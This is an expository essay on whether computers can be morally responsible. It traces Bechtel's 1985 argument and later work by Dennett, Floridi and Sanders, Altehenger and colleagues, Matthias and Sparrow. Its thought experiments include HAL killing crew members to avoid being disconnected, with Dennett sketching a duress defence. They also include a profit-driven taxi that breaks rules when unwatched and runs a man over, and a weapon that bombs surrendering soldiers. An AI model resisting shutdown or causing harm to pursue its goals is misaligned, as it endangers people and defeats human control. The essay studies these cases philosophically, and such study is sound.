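# William Bechtel's 1985 argument that computers could be responsible, and the later debate on machine agency and responsibility gaps

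## Bechtel's 1985 argument, the first objections, and who cited it

William Bechtel is an American philosopher of mind and science. In the 1990s he taught at Washington University in St. Louis and wrote books on neural networks and on how scientists break complex systems into parts. In his 1985 paper *Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems*, published in *Metaphilosophy*, he argued that a computer system could have intentional states, which are states about something, as a belief can be about the weather. He concluded that the system could therefore be responsible for its decisions, while people would remain responsible for preparing it.

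Most writers on computers and harm were asking which person to hold responsible. The question came up in the 1980s with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, which over two years gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Merel Noorman recounts the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all played a part, and the investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, found it hard to blame any single person. Bechtel's paper argued that the computer itself could be responsible. Later philosophers have asked about chess programs, software agents, machines that learn and weapons that pick their own targets, and they still disagree about whether a machine can be to blame.

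### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of the word. Kari Gwen Coleman uses them to frame the subject in an earlier entry with the same title as Noorman's, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*:

- Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as a hospital physicist's duty to check a machine before patients use it.
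- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. The Therac-25 was causally responsible for overdoses in the way that a storm is causally responsible for a flood.
- Liability-responsibility means having to answer for a harm in law, through punishment or compensation.
- Capacity-responsibility means having the abilities that make someone answerable in the first place: to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in their light, and to control one's conduct accordingly.

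Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or outcome. It differs from causing the outcome and from having to pay compensation for it, and it presupposes the capacities on Hart's list. Nobody blames a storm, because it cannot understand a rule or control what it does. Coleman therefore treats the question about computers as one of capacity, asking whether they can understand and control what they do, and in particular whether they can act intentionally.

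Philosophers dispute the exact conditions for blame, but Noorman finds three in most accounts: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to choose. In computing, often no single person or machine meets all three. A programmer may have finished work years before an accident and had no way to foresee how a hospital would use the code. The machine did the damage, but it is far from clear that it knew or chose anything.

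The philosopher Joel Feinberg's older analysis of fault helps explain why people are tempted to blame computers. On his account, someone is at fault for a harm if their act caused it, the act made harm inappropriately likely (by intention or negligence), and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote on accountability in computing in the 1990s, pointed out that the designer or programmer typically meets the condition about faulty conduct, while the user meets the one about cause. Coleman observes that a computer can appear to meet both, since it is often the nearest cause of the harm and people readily treat it as meaning to do what it does. Experiments by Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett, and by Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass, confirm that people attribute responsibility to computers, though they may be wrong to do so.

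### Intentionality and intentional systems

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. The usage goes back to Franz Brentano in 1874, as Bechtel notes in his later paper *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* (1996). Brentano stressed how odd this relation is. Unlike kicking a ball, fearing something does not require that it exist, so a child can be afraid of an imaginary monster.

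An intentional state is a state that is about something, and intending to do something is only one kind. Someone who believes that it is raining is in an intentional state but need not intend anything. "Intentional" and "intending" are easy to confuse, and the difference matters in this debate because people are usually blamed for what they meant to do or carelessly failed to do. Showing that a machine has intentional states does not yet show that it meant any harm.

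Bechtel started from the work of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who in 1971 described a way of ascribing beliefs and desires to machines. Dennett's example was a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could work from the physics of the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. A player who knew the program could work out what the computer would do if nothing malfunctioned. Or the player could assume that the program is rational, credit the machine with knowing the rules and wanting to win, and work out the best move. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance, and he called anything it works on an intentional system. He was still using the idea in the 1996 draft *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, which describes the chess computer Deep Blue as an intentional system.

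Dennett's test for an intentional system was practical. In a passage that Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he wrote that the success of the stance does not depend on whether the object *really* has beliefs. This makes it easy for something to count as an intentional system, perhaps too easy for the purpose of assigning blame. A player may beat a chess program by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, but whether the program did anything that could deserve praise or blame seems to be a separate question.

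### The argument in steps

Coleman condenses Bechtel's paper into two sentences, and Stahl, in *Responsible computers?*, a 2006 article on whether people should ascribe responsibility to machines, adds a few details. From these the argument comes out as follows:

1. Nothing can be responsible for a decision unless it has intentional states. Coleman leaves this premise unstated, but the "therefore" that leads from intentionality to responsibility in the summary depends on it.
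2. A computer can have intentional states. According to Coleman, Bechtel supports this with a modified version of Dennett's account of intentional systems.
3. Computers could therefore be responsible for their intentional decisions. This is the conclusion as Coleman reports it.
4. People may not bear responsibility for those decisions themselves, but they will still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility". Coleman and Stahl both quote these words, which stand on page 297, the second page of the paper.

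How Bechtel modified Dennett matters a great deal, but neither Coleman nor Stahl explains it, though Stahl gives two clues. He reports Bechtel as arguing that information systems have something like an internal decision structure, and he cites Bechtel again when he suggests that computers may have to become more adaptable to their environment. Both clues concern the machine itself, whereas Dennett's test is how well an observer can predict a thing's behaviour. A decision structure exists or doesn't regardless of who is watching. So Bechtel seems to have wanted intentional states that are more than a useful way of talking, which would make sense in an argument about blame.

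His later work suggests the same. In 1996 Bechtel referred to conditions for intentionality that AI systems with robotic bodies seem to satisfy, and recommended putting neural networks into robots to create "genuine intentionality". However, this reading of the 1985 argument is an inference from Stahl's remarks and from papers of the 1990s, and the original may have been more modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* compare the argument to Terrell Ward Bynum's account in the same issue of *Metaphilosophy*, in a paper on artificial intelligence, biology and intentional states.

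Even if computers can have genuine intentional states, it does not directly follow that they can be responsible, because having such states may be necessary for responsibility but not enough for it. A dog believes that its dinner is in the cupboard, and a two-year-old wants a sibling's toy, but few people would hold either of them morally responsible. They lack two abilities on Hart's list, which are to grasp what the norms require and to govern their conduct by it.

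Bechtel's claim that computers "could" be responsible can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, he showed that nothing about intentionality rules computers out. That would be a real result, since many people thought computers' supposed lack of intentionality was permanent, and it was one of the main reasons for ruling them out. On a strong reading, any computer that makes decisions with intentional states is already responsible for those decisions. This would require further premises about norms and self-control, and neither Coleman nor Stahl attributes any to Bechtel.

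John Ladd, who wrote on computers and moral responsibility in 1989, thought it "a bit of an anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to systems. But he also held that one person's responsibility for something does not rule out others being responsible for it too. If so, a computer and its designers could both be responsible for the same decision. To defend his division of labour, in which people answer only for the preparation, Bechtel would need a separate reason, such as their lack of control over what the machine later decides.

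In 1999, H. S. Thompson made a proposal that suggests what preparation might involve. Society trains, certifies and assesses people before it lets them take on responsible work, and Thompson wanted similar measures for computer systems. Under such a scheme, a court or an employer could look for a specific failure of preparation, such as a skipped assessment.

### Snapper on regret

J. W. Snapper's *Responsibility for Computer-Based Errors* appeared immediately before Bechtel's paper in the same volume of *Metaphilosophy*. It is directly relevant to whether decision-making is enough for responsibility, though Coleman does not present it as a reply to Bechtel.

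Snapper was concerned with well-designed computers that work properly but still make errors. He held that computers are capable of deliberate choice, rejecting the view that they never really choose because the programmer controls the program and through it the output. But following Aristotle's analysis of responsibility, he argued that a computer cannot have the appropriate mental attitude towards its decisions, such as regret. Its decisions are therefore not voluntary, and it cannot be morally responsible for them.

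Aristotle connected whether an act is voluntary with how the agent feels about it afterwards. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he treats an act done in ignorance as contrary to the agent's will only if the agent later regrets it. One way to read Snapper's point is that a thing that can never be glad or sorry about what it did has no will for the act to express or violate.

Stahl gives a more practical reason why feelings matter. Blame and punishment serve partly to deter, and a threat deters only someone who cares what happens to them. A computer may calculate the consequences better than any person and still have nothing that motivates it to act on them.

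The objection is good, but it has to be about the capacity for regret, because people also blame wrongdoers who feel none, and often blame them more. It also leaves open whether a different kind of machine might have that capacity. Bechtel wrote in 1996 that he would "simply assume" that AI research would go on to produce agents that resemble humans in their decision making, including their motivational states. He thereby conceded that motivation matters, but he was making an assumption about future engineering and gave no argument that such states would amount to regret.

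Snapper did find a use for holding computers legally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, he proposed an arrangement like a doctor's malpractice insurance, under which a computer could be liable in civil but not criminal cases. The insurance would pay the reparations or fines a court ordered, and rising premiums would push the people who pay them to improve the system. Victims would get compensation without anyone having to decide whether the machine deserved blame.

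### Friedman, Kahn and the Chinese room

In 1992, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn went further than Snapper and denied that computers have intentionality at all. They agreed with Bechtel that responsibility requires intentionality, so they concluded that computers cannot be moral agents. They argued that a program designed to seem like a person encourages users to blame it, and they recommended interfaces that let people handle files and objects directly, without an apparent intermediary. They also preferred systems that recommend an action and leave a person to accept or reject it.

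They relied on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, for the claim about intentionality. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The replies look to Chinese readers like a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of the writing. He argued that a computer running a program also only handles shapes according to rules, so running a program cannot be enough to give a machine understanding, or states that are about anything.

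Searle held that people's mental states have *intrinsic* intentionality. The words in a book, by contrast, are about things only because readers take them that way, and he thought the same was true of the symbols in a computer.

Bechtel answered the point about people in a note to his 1996 paper, drawing on work with Adele Abrahamsen. He argued that humans have more than one system for representing things, and that language lets them represent their own representations. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, can also say what the belief is about. This makes it seem as if people have direct knowledge of what their thoughts are about, which Bechtel called an illusion. He thought that one representational system was only specifying the contents of another, and that this did not distinguish people from AI systems in principle.

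If Bechtel is right, Searle cannot use people's certainty about their own meanings as evidence for a special property that machines lack. The reply also weakens the Chinese room argument somewhat, because the evidence that the man in the room understands nothing is his own report. But Bechtel aimed it at only "part of Searle's argument". It does not address the claim that rules for handling shapes can never produce meaning, and anyone who thinks computers can have intentional states must still explain how those states come to be about anything. The usual explanation is contact with the world through a body that senses and acts, and Bechtel's interest in robots suggests that he favoured it too. Searle had considered robots in 1980 and was not persuaded, because signals from a camera would reach the man in the room as more shapes. Philosophers have not settled that disagreement. Friedman and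 Kahn's conclusion about responsibility is only as secure as Searle's argument, but their advice on design could be sound even if Searle was wrong, since there are other good reasons to keep a person in charge of a decision.

### Who cited the paper

Coleman's entry gives Bechtel's argument a short paragraph. It also groups Bechtel with Ladd, James Moor, Nissenbaum and Arthur Kuflik, who all agree, Coleman writes, that responsible people cannot responsibly hand over all responsibility to computers. Ladd wanted people to keep the ability to take back control wherever an error could be disastrous. Moor would let computers decide where tests show them to be competent, except about our basic goals and values. Kuflik compared dealing with a computer to dealing with a human expert such as a doctor, and distinguished the power to override single decisions from periodic review. Unlike the others,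 Bechtel held that the computer itself could be responsible for part of what happens, but his place in the group shows that this view did not commit him to excusing people from responsibility.

Noorman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaced Coleman's in 2012. The current version, which Noorman revised in 2023, cites Bechtel once, in parentheses, as one of two references for the idea that advances in computing challenge the human monopoly on moral responsibility. Bechtel cited his 1985 paper himself in 1996, but gave its date as 1984.

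Among later authors, Stahl made the clearest use of Bechtel's paper, though he rejected its main conclusion. He held that computers are not free, and that they have no intentions because they lack consciousness in the human sense. He proposed instead "quasi-responsibility", which people would ascribe to a machine whenever doing so had good social effects, whether or not it met the usual conditions for responsibility. Holding a company's planning software quasi-responsible could mean, for instance, that a court forbids its further use. Stahl used Bechtel's point about internal decision structure to support the claim that computers can be said to make decisions, and he used Bechtel's sentence about preparing these systems as a reminder that designers, managers and users still have duties of their own.

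The best-known contributions to the later debate do not cite Bechtel's paper. Andreas Matthias (2004) and Deborah Johnson (2006) do not list it, although Johnson's article appeared in the same journal issue as Stahl's. Dennett does not list it in his 1996 draft either, even though Bechtel had built on Dennett's own idea to reach a similar question. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), cite Dennett's chapter on HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, but not Bechtel. These omissions are not rejections of Bechtel's argument. The later arguments may still count for or against his, but they were not written as replies to him.

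The paper was not hard to find, at least by the mid-2000s. Coleman's entry was already in the spring 2005 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) remarked that discussions of computers and responsibility typically do not even consider that the machine might be responsible. Dennett's chapter was the most serious philosophical defence of the idea that he knew of, and Sparrow's notes do not mention Bechtel.

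## Machines as agents: Dennett, and Floridi and Sanders

In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Daniel Dennett considered whether a machine could be guilty. HAL runs a spaceship, discovers that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and kills one of them along with the crew members in hibernation. His February 1996 draft, *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, goes through Dennett's argument step by step.

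The draft begins with a real death, which a Philadelphia newspaper reported in 1981. At a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan, a malfunctioning robot arm pushed a repairman against a milling machine and crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the robot down. Machines kill workers every day, and Dennett thought this death was reported in Philadelphia only because people imagine that a robot might have a mind and so might commit murder.

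In Anglo-American law, murder requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a killing. The dictionary that Dennett quotes divides *mens rea* into purpose, belief and negligence, none of which is a feeling. A cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty for lacking emotion, and Dennett added that Spock, the emotionless officer in *Star Trek*, would fully meet the requirement. Dennett thought that many computer programs already had purposes and beliefs of this unemotional kind.

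This counts against Snapper, who had argued that computers cannot be responsible because they cannot regret their decisions. But the legal rule that guilt does not require remorse developed for human defendants, nearly all of whom can feel it, so the rule is weak evidence about a defendant that cannot. Legal guilt also differs from moral responsibility, and Dennett went on to require more than legal guilt.

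### Credit for a chess game

Dennett asked about credit rather than blame because a chess computer has few chances to do wrong, since it cannot even consider cheating. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to take an exposed pawn. According to Dennett, its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, would never have dared to try this. Dennett argued that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov because it had found the moves, and that Hsu and his team deserved congratulations only as Kasparov's teachers and parents do when he wins. In the 2026 dispute over credit for proofs that AI produces, the mathematician Guo (2026) takes the opposite side in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, treating AI as a tool and reserving credit for the human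 input that standard AI tools could not have replaced.

The comparison with teachers supports a claim Bechtel needed, that people can be responsible for preparing a system without themselves doing what it later does. However, credit for a chess move is a judgement of skill. Dennett accepted this, and wrote in the draft that being Kasparov's opponent "is not good enough, surely, for full moral responsibility".

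Dennett thought Deep Blue lacked two things, one of which was higher-order intentionality, having beliefs or desires about one's own or others' beliefs and desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers fixed that habit in advance. It cannot notice a bad habit in its own thinking, criticise it and change it. In the draft, he called higher-order intentionality "a necessary condition for moral responsibility", and admitted that he had not found a good source of detailed information about how Deep Blue worked.

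The other requirement was knowledge of the human world. A grandmaster might throw a game to save a life or keep a promise, and people might blame one who refused. Deep Blue could not make that choice, because it had no information about anything beyond the board. Dennett asked only for "a modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition", since even people who are very bad at imagining other people's lives are held responsible.

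### HAL's defence

HAL has both. It remarks that it has not seen anything quite like a certain fault before, so it recognises that the situation is new. It also complains of a suspicion it cannot get rid of, which is a thought about one of its own thoughts. A modern chatbot can easily produce the same sentences, so they are weaker evidence than they were in 1996. Dennett saw part of this problem. He wondered whether HAL's professed enthusiasm for the mission was sincere or a canned ploy, and replied that only something capable of meaning what it says could also fail to mean it.

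He then considered whether HAL had an excuse:

- **Insanity.** HAL might have states enough like emotions to break down as people do. Evidence of a breakdown, whether from a damaged chip or from the strain of the mission, would justify a verdict of diminished responsibility.
- **Brainwashing.** The novel describes HAL as trained for its mission. Training becomes brainwashing, on Dennett's account, when the trainee can no longer respond to reasons and new evidence.
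- **Duress.** HAL was defending itself. Imagining himself as its lawyer, Dennett argued that disconnecting HAL was assault and not murder, because someone could put the memory units back. If HAL did not know this, its ignorance might excuse it, and its trainers might be to blame for not telling it.

The draft reaches no verdict, but these excuses, such as duress, make sense only for something that could have been responsible, unlike the robot arm in Akashi.

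Dennett's account fills in much of what Bechtel's lacked. It explains that a dog that steals its dinner is not to blame because it cannot examine its desire for the food and decide against acting on it. Dennett's two conditions are close to the abilities on Hart's list, understanding and self-control. His remark about HAL's trainers also implies that people still have something like the duty of preparation that Bechtel gave them.

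Bechtel and Dennett differ more over why a machine would need a body. Bechtel wanted to put neural networks into robots to give them genuine intentionality. Dennett also favoured robots, but for a practical reason. He thought that writing HAL's knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries, so he put his hopes in Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose builders planned to give it a kind of infancy. Once one machine had learned from a real life, he argued, engineers could copy it thousands of times, and each copy would deserve the same moral standing as the original.

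HAL is fictional, though, and is conscious only because Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, made it so. Dennett's argument therefore explains what a machine would have to be like to be guilty, but it does not show that any such machine exists.

### Floridi and Sanders's matchboxes

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then both at Oxford, required much less than Dennett did. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* they defended a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi later restated the argument, with its examples, in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

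They held that whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it. A level of abstraction is the set of observable features under which someone describes a system. A buyer might describe a car by its price and colour, and a mechanic by the state of its engine. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
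- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi classifies things by how they would appear to someone watching them through a video camera for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the three conditions, a postbox is only interactive, a pendulum is only autonomous, and a person meets all three.

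His most detailed example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. An operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead picked for each move. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win with four. Losing moves gradually disappear, and after enough games Menace never loses.

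Someone who watches Menace play a single game can see that it is interactive and autonomous, but cannot see it learn. Over a whole tournament its play visibly changes, so to its opponent it is also adaptable and counts as an agent. But an observer who can look into the matchboxes sees that Menace has always followed the same rule, drawing a bead from the box for the current position, and that only the number of beads has changed. At this level Menace is not adaptable, and so is not an agent. Floridi thought the opponent's view was the natural one for most modern software, because its users cannot read the code.

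An agent is a *moral* agent if it can do things that cause good or evil. Floridi imagines a camera in a hospital recording two agents, H and W. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human being and the other is software, but the recording does not show which is which. He argues that if H and W are indistinguishable at this level, both are moral agents.

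To say whether such an agent is good or bad, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold. People choose a function f of the observable features x₁, …, xₙ and a tolerance t, and the agent is morally good as long as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t.

For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 1 percent, a filter that gets 3 percent wrong is morally bad. Floridi says that Menace, sold as a computer game, would behave unethically if it still lost after a reasonable learning period, because customers would win too easily. Most people would call that a faulty product. Floridi acknowledges that the people who set the tolerance make the moral judgement in these cases.

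### Accountable but not to blame

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which most writers on blame keep together. In their usage, an agent is accountable for a morally good or bad act if it is the source of that act, whether or not it deserves blame. It is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so Floridi calls him accountable for both acts but not responsible for them. A rescue dog that finds a missing person is likewise accountable for something good, though to the dog the search is a game.

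Floridi applies the same distinction to HAL. If HAL meets the three conditions, it is accountable for the deaths. It is to blame only if it also has a mental and intentional life, which he regards as science fiction. So he and Sanders keep Bechtel's requirement of intentional states for blame but drop it for moral agency. They can therefore treat a machine as a moral agent without settling whether computers can have such states, which Bechtel had to show before he could address their responsibility.

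Floridi also proposes measures for dealing with a bad machine agent, similar to those societies use on human offenders: monitor and modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already do much the same when they repair, quarantine or delete a file. He does not regard these measures as punishment, just as people who build higher banks to prevent flooding are not punishing the river.

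He holds that engineers remain responsible for what they design, a view close to Bechtel's division of labour. He compares the engineers to the parents of a grown man who is a serial killer. People may bitterly blame the parents for how they raised him, but only the son goes to prison.

Floridi considers four reasons for denying that such machines are moral agents. One is that they have no goals. He replies that many programs already pursue goals, so requiring goals would not separate them from people. Another is that machines have no intentions. Floridi answers that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that a moral theory concerned with consequences could count even a mindless human body as a source of good and harm. This is a fair reply about the source of an act, but people routinely infer one another's intentions, and courts depend on these inferences.

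Floridi and Sanders have less to offer on freedom. They say that artificial agents are free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But Menace, a matchbox machine that plays noughts and crosses, is non-deterministic because somebody draws its beads at random, and this gives the machine no control over what it does.

The last objection, and the only one Floridi finds strong, is that machines are not responsible for what they do. He agrees that praising or blaming a phone app would be ridiculous, but he denies that moral judgement is only about responsibility. Parents correct small children long before holding them responsible, and to do so they have to know which child misbehaved.

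People already trace floods to rivers and rebuild the banks without calling the river a moral agent. If accountability, as distinct from responsibility, permits only this kind of response, it may be little more than Hart's causal responsibility with the added condition that the cause can learn. Floridi can answer that calling a machine a moral agent has practical value, because it lets people deal with a dangerous system immediately instead of first looking for a human culprit. That is a good reason to act on the machine, but people can do so even if it is not a moral agent.

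A 2008 paper, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, objects to the choice of level. It contrasts the user's view of an agent with that of the designer, who can see the table that controls what the agent does. It argues that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Floridi's book contains a possible reply: if describing an agent in more detail were enough to remove its moral agency, neuroscience might one day remove everyone's. This reply would be strong if the only issue were how much detail to include, but a designer has usually chosen the table and could have chosen another, while no neuroscientist chose the brains of the people they study. The designer's level seems the right one for finding out who could have prevented a harm. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) recently assessed whether Floridi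 and Sanders's theory gives good grounds for calling AI systems moral agents.

### The ruthless taxi

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) defends the stronger claim that Floridi rejects. It argues that some present and near-future AI systems can deserve blame in what philosophers call the attributability sense. An agent deserves blame in this sense when its act makes it fitting to ascribe a bad trait to it and to disapprove. For example, stepping on someone's foot shows that a woman is cruel if she does it to cause pain, but shows nothing about her if she was pushed.

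Their condition for blame comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) and concerns intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of one for something right or good.

Altehenger and colleagues discuss Tesber, an imaginary self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. Tesber has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching. One night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. It cannot drive around him, and stopping would take time, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless, and they argue that Tesber is too.

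Altehenger and colleagues first have to show that a taxi can want anything. On a common view in the philosophy of mind, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do what it believes will bring profit. Arpaly and Schroeder hold instead that an intrinsic desire is part of a system that learns from rewards. For example, someone wants people to smile at them if seeing a smile tends to produce a signal that reinforces whatever they just did. Many AI systems learn this way. A third view ties desire to feelings of pleasure and displeasure. On that view, Altehenger and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet rule out that machines have desires.

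The missing desire must also explain the killing. A drought can explain why crops failed because rain could easily have come. The failure of aliens to bring eternal life to Earth can't explain it, even though the crops would have survived if they had. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and then it would have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues use the same condition to excuse dogs and toddlers, whose biology keeps them from having such a desire.

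This has the odd consequence that Tesber is blameworthy partly because its programmers could so easily have made it better, which is also an excellent reason to blame them. Bechtel could accept both judgements, since he held people responsible for preparing the machine.

Altehenger and colleagues do not cite Bechtel, but like him they make a machine's responsibility depend on its having intentional states, since they require it to have desires, which are intentional states. They require only "minds in a minimal sense", without consciousness or emotions. Unlike the surviving summaries of Bechtel's argument, they specify which states matter and how these must be connected to the act. They require less than Dennett does, because Tesber needs no beliefs about its own beliefs. The blame they defend is correspondingly mild. It involves disapproval but no resentment, and it does not imply that the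 machine deserves punishment.

In a companion paper, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI can still serve many of the purposes of blaming people, such as protesting against what happened or starting a conversation about it. Stahl had defended quasi-responsibility on similar practical grounds. But Altehenger and colleagues want to show that the blame is also deserved in the attributability sense, because blaming something that isn't blameworthy is a mistake even when it does some good.

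The comparison between the two drivers is the weak point. The human driver ignores the value of the man's life though he can understand it, while Tesber may have no idea that lives matter. Tesber lacks the desire to spare the man, but whether that makes it ruthless depends on whether one can be indifferent to something one cannot understand. Altehenger and colleagues assume that lacking the desire is enough, but anyone who takes Hart's capacities seriously will require more than the lack of a desire.

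Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raised a different objection in 2019. They argued that robots cannot be responsible because they get their goals and values from engineers, which makes them like people whom someone has manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless man is ruthless even if evil neuroscientists made him so. This reply works for the mild blame they have in mind, but it would not justify punishing the man, and it does not help Bechtel if he meant responsibility in a fuller sense. Preparing a machine more thoroughly to take responsibility also makes its character more the work of the people who prepare it.

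## When no one can fairly be blamed: Bechtel in 1996, Matthias and Sparrow

Engineers often cannot predict what a machine that learns will do, and it may be unfair to blame them for harm they could not foresee. Bechtel discussed this problem in the notes to his 1996 paper on neural networks, eight years before Andreas Matthias named it the responsibility gap. The philosopher Larry May had suggested to him that designers of unpredictable systems are like people who get drunk. A drunk may behave unpredictably, but people still hold him responsible because he chose to drink.

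Bechtel thought the two situations were very different, because designers build these systems expecting them to do a lot of good, such as solving problems better than people can. He compared designers to parents instead. Parents hope their children will turn out well, though some children will do great harm in ways nobody can predict. Parents who did their best to bring a child up properly are not responsible for what the child does as an adult. Bechtel held that designers who take due precautions are likewise not responsible for what their systems do.

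This makes his earlier idea of preparation more definite by limiting what designers owe. However, people readily excuse the parents of an adult criminal partly because they can blame the criminal. Bechtel thought a machine could take over responsibility in a similar way. Anyone who excuses careful designers but doubts that machines can be responsible has nobody left to blame.

Bechtel also asked whether switching off an AI system would punish it. He thought the answer depended partly on whether the system had interests, and noted that researchers in artificial life were trying to build systems with something like interests. He did not pursue the question, but it became important once philosophers began to ask what to do with a robot that commits a crime.

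### Matthias's learning automata

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reached a similar conclusion about designers by considering how much control they have. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, which lets the operator decide what to do with it. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
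3. A learning automaton, Matthias's term for a machine that changes its own rules of behaviour through experience, upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends more and more on what it encounters in use, so control passes from the programmer to the environment.
4. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The programmer cannot eliminate them all without stopping it from learning.
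5. Such machines will therefore sometimes cause harm that nobody had enough control over to be responsible for.

Matthias called these cases a responsibility gap. He accepted that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. For example, an engineer on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss. He was worried because learning machines would make such cases much more common, and he did not think people would give the machines up.

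One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this failure.

A more serious example is a program by Zhou and colleagues that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Matthias imagined its use in poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The designers had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm could cause a healthy patient great distress and expense. Matthias argued that, provided users clearly knew the program's limits, the programmer would not be to blame, having done everything possible to prevent the more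 dangerous error. Requiring a human expert to check each diagnosis would not help, since the program was meant for places without one.

This example does not show much about learning. The designers knew there would be false alarms but could not predict which patients would get them. The same is true of an ordinary blood test with a known error rate. If nobody is to blame for the false alarm, that is because the risk was worth taking, which would be true even if the program had never learned anything. The elevator suits Matthias's argument better because it keeps learning in the building where it works, though the harm is much smaller.

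Matthias also relied on the claim that nobody can look at a neural network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and directly read what it has learned. This is still largely true, though less so than in 2004, because researchers now have tools that recover some of this information.

In a footnote, Matthias set aside the question of whether machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns "the human part of the human–machine relationship". His argument therefore neither uses nor refutes Bechtel's claim that a computer could be responsible. Even if Bechtel was right, the elevator and the cancer program would not be responsible, since neither understands anything about right and wrong, though a more sophisticated machine might be.

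### Sparrow's war crime

In 2007, Sparrow imagined such a machine, an autonomous weapon system that selects and attacks targets without direct human oversight. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the attack would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial when the machine does it.

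Sparrow would blame the designers if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Like Bechtel, he compared the designers to parents whose children have left their care.

The commanding officer is the next candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the people they kill. Armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. But if an autonomous weapon really chooses its own targets, as a shell does not, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow thought that at some point it would become unfair to blame the officer.

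The remaining candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow held that anything morally responsible must be a fitting target of punishment or reward, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. People would also have to care enough about its suffering to feel they had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubted that machines would ever meet these conditions. If they did, sending them to war would be as bad as sending human soldiers, and there would be little point in building them.

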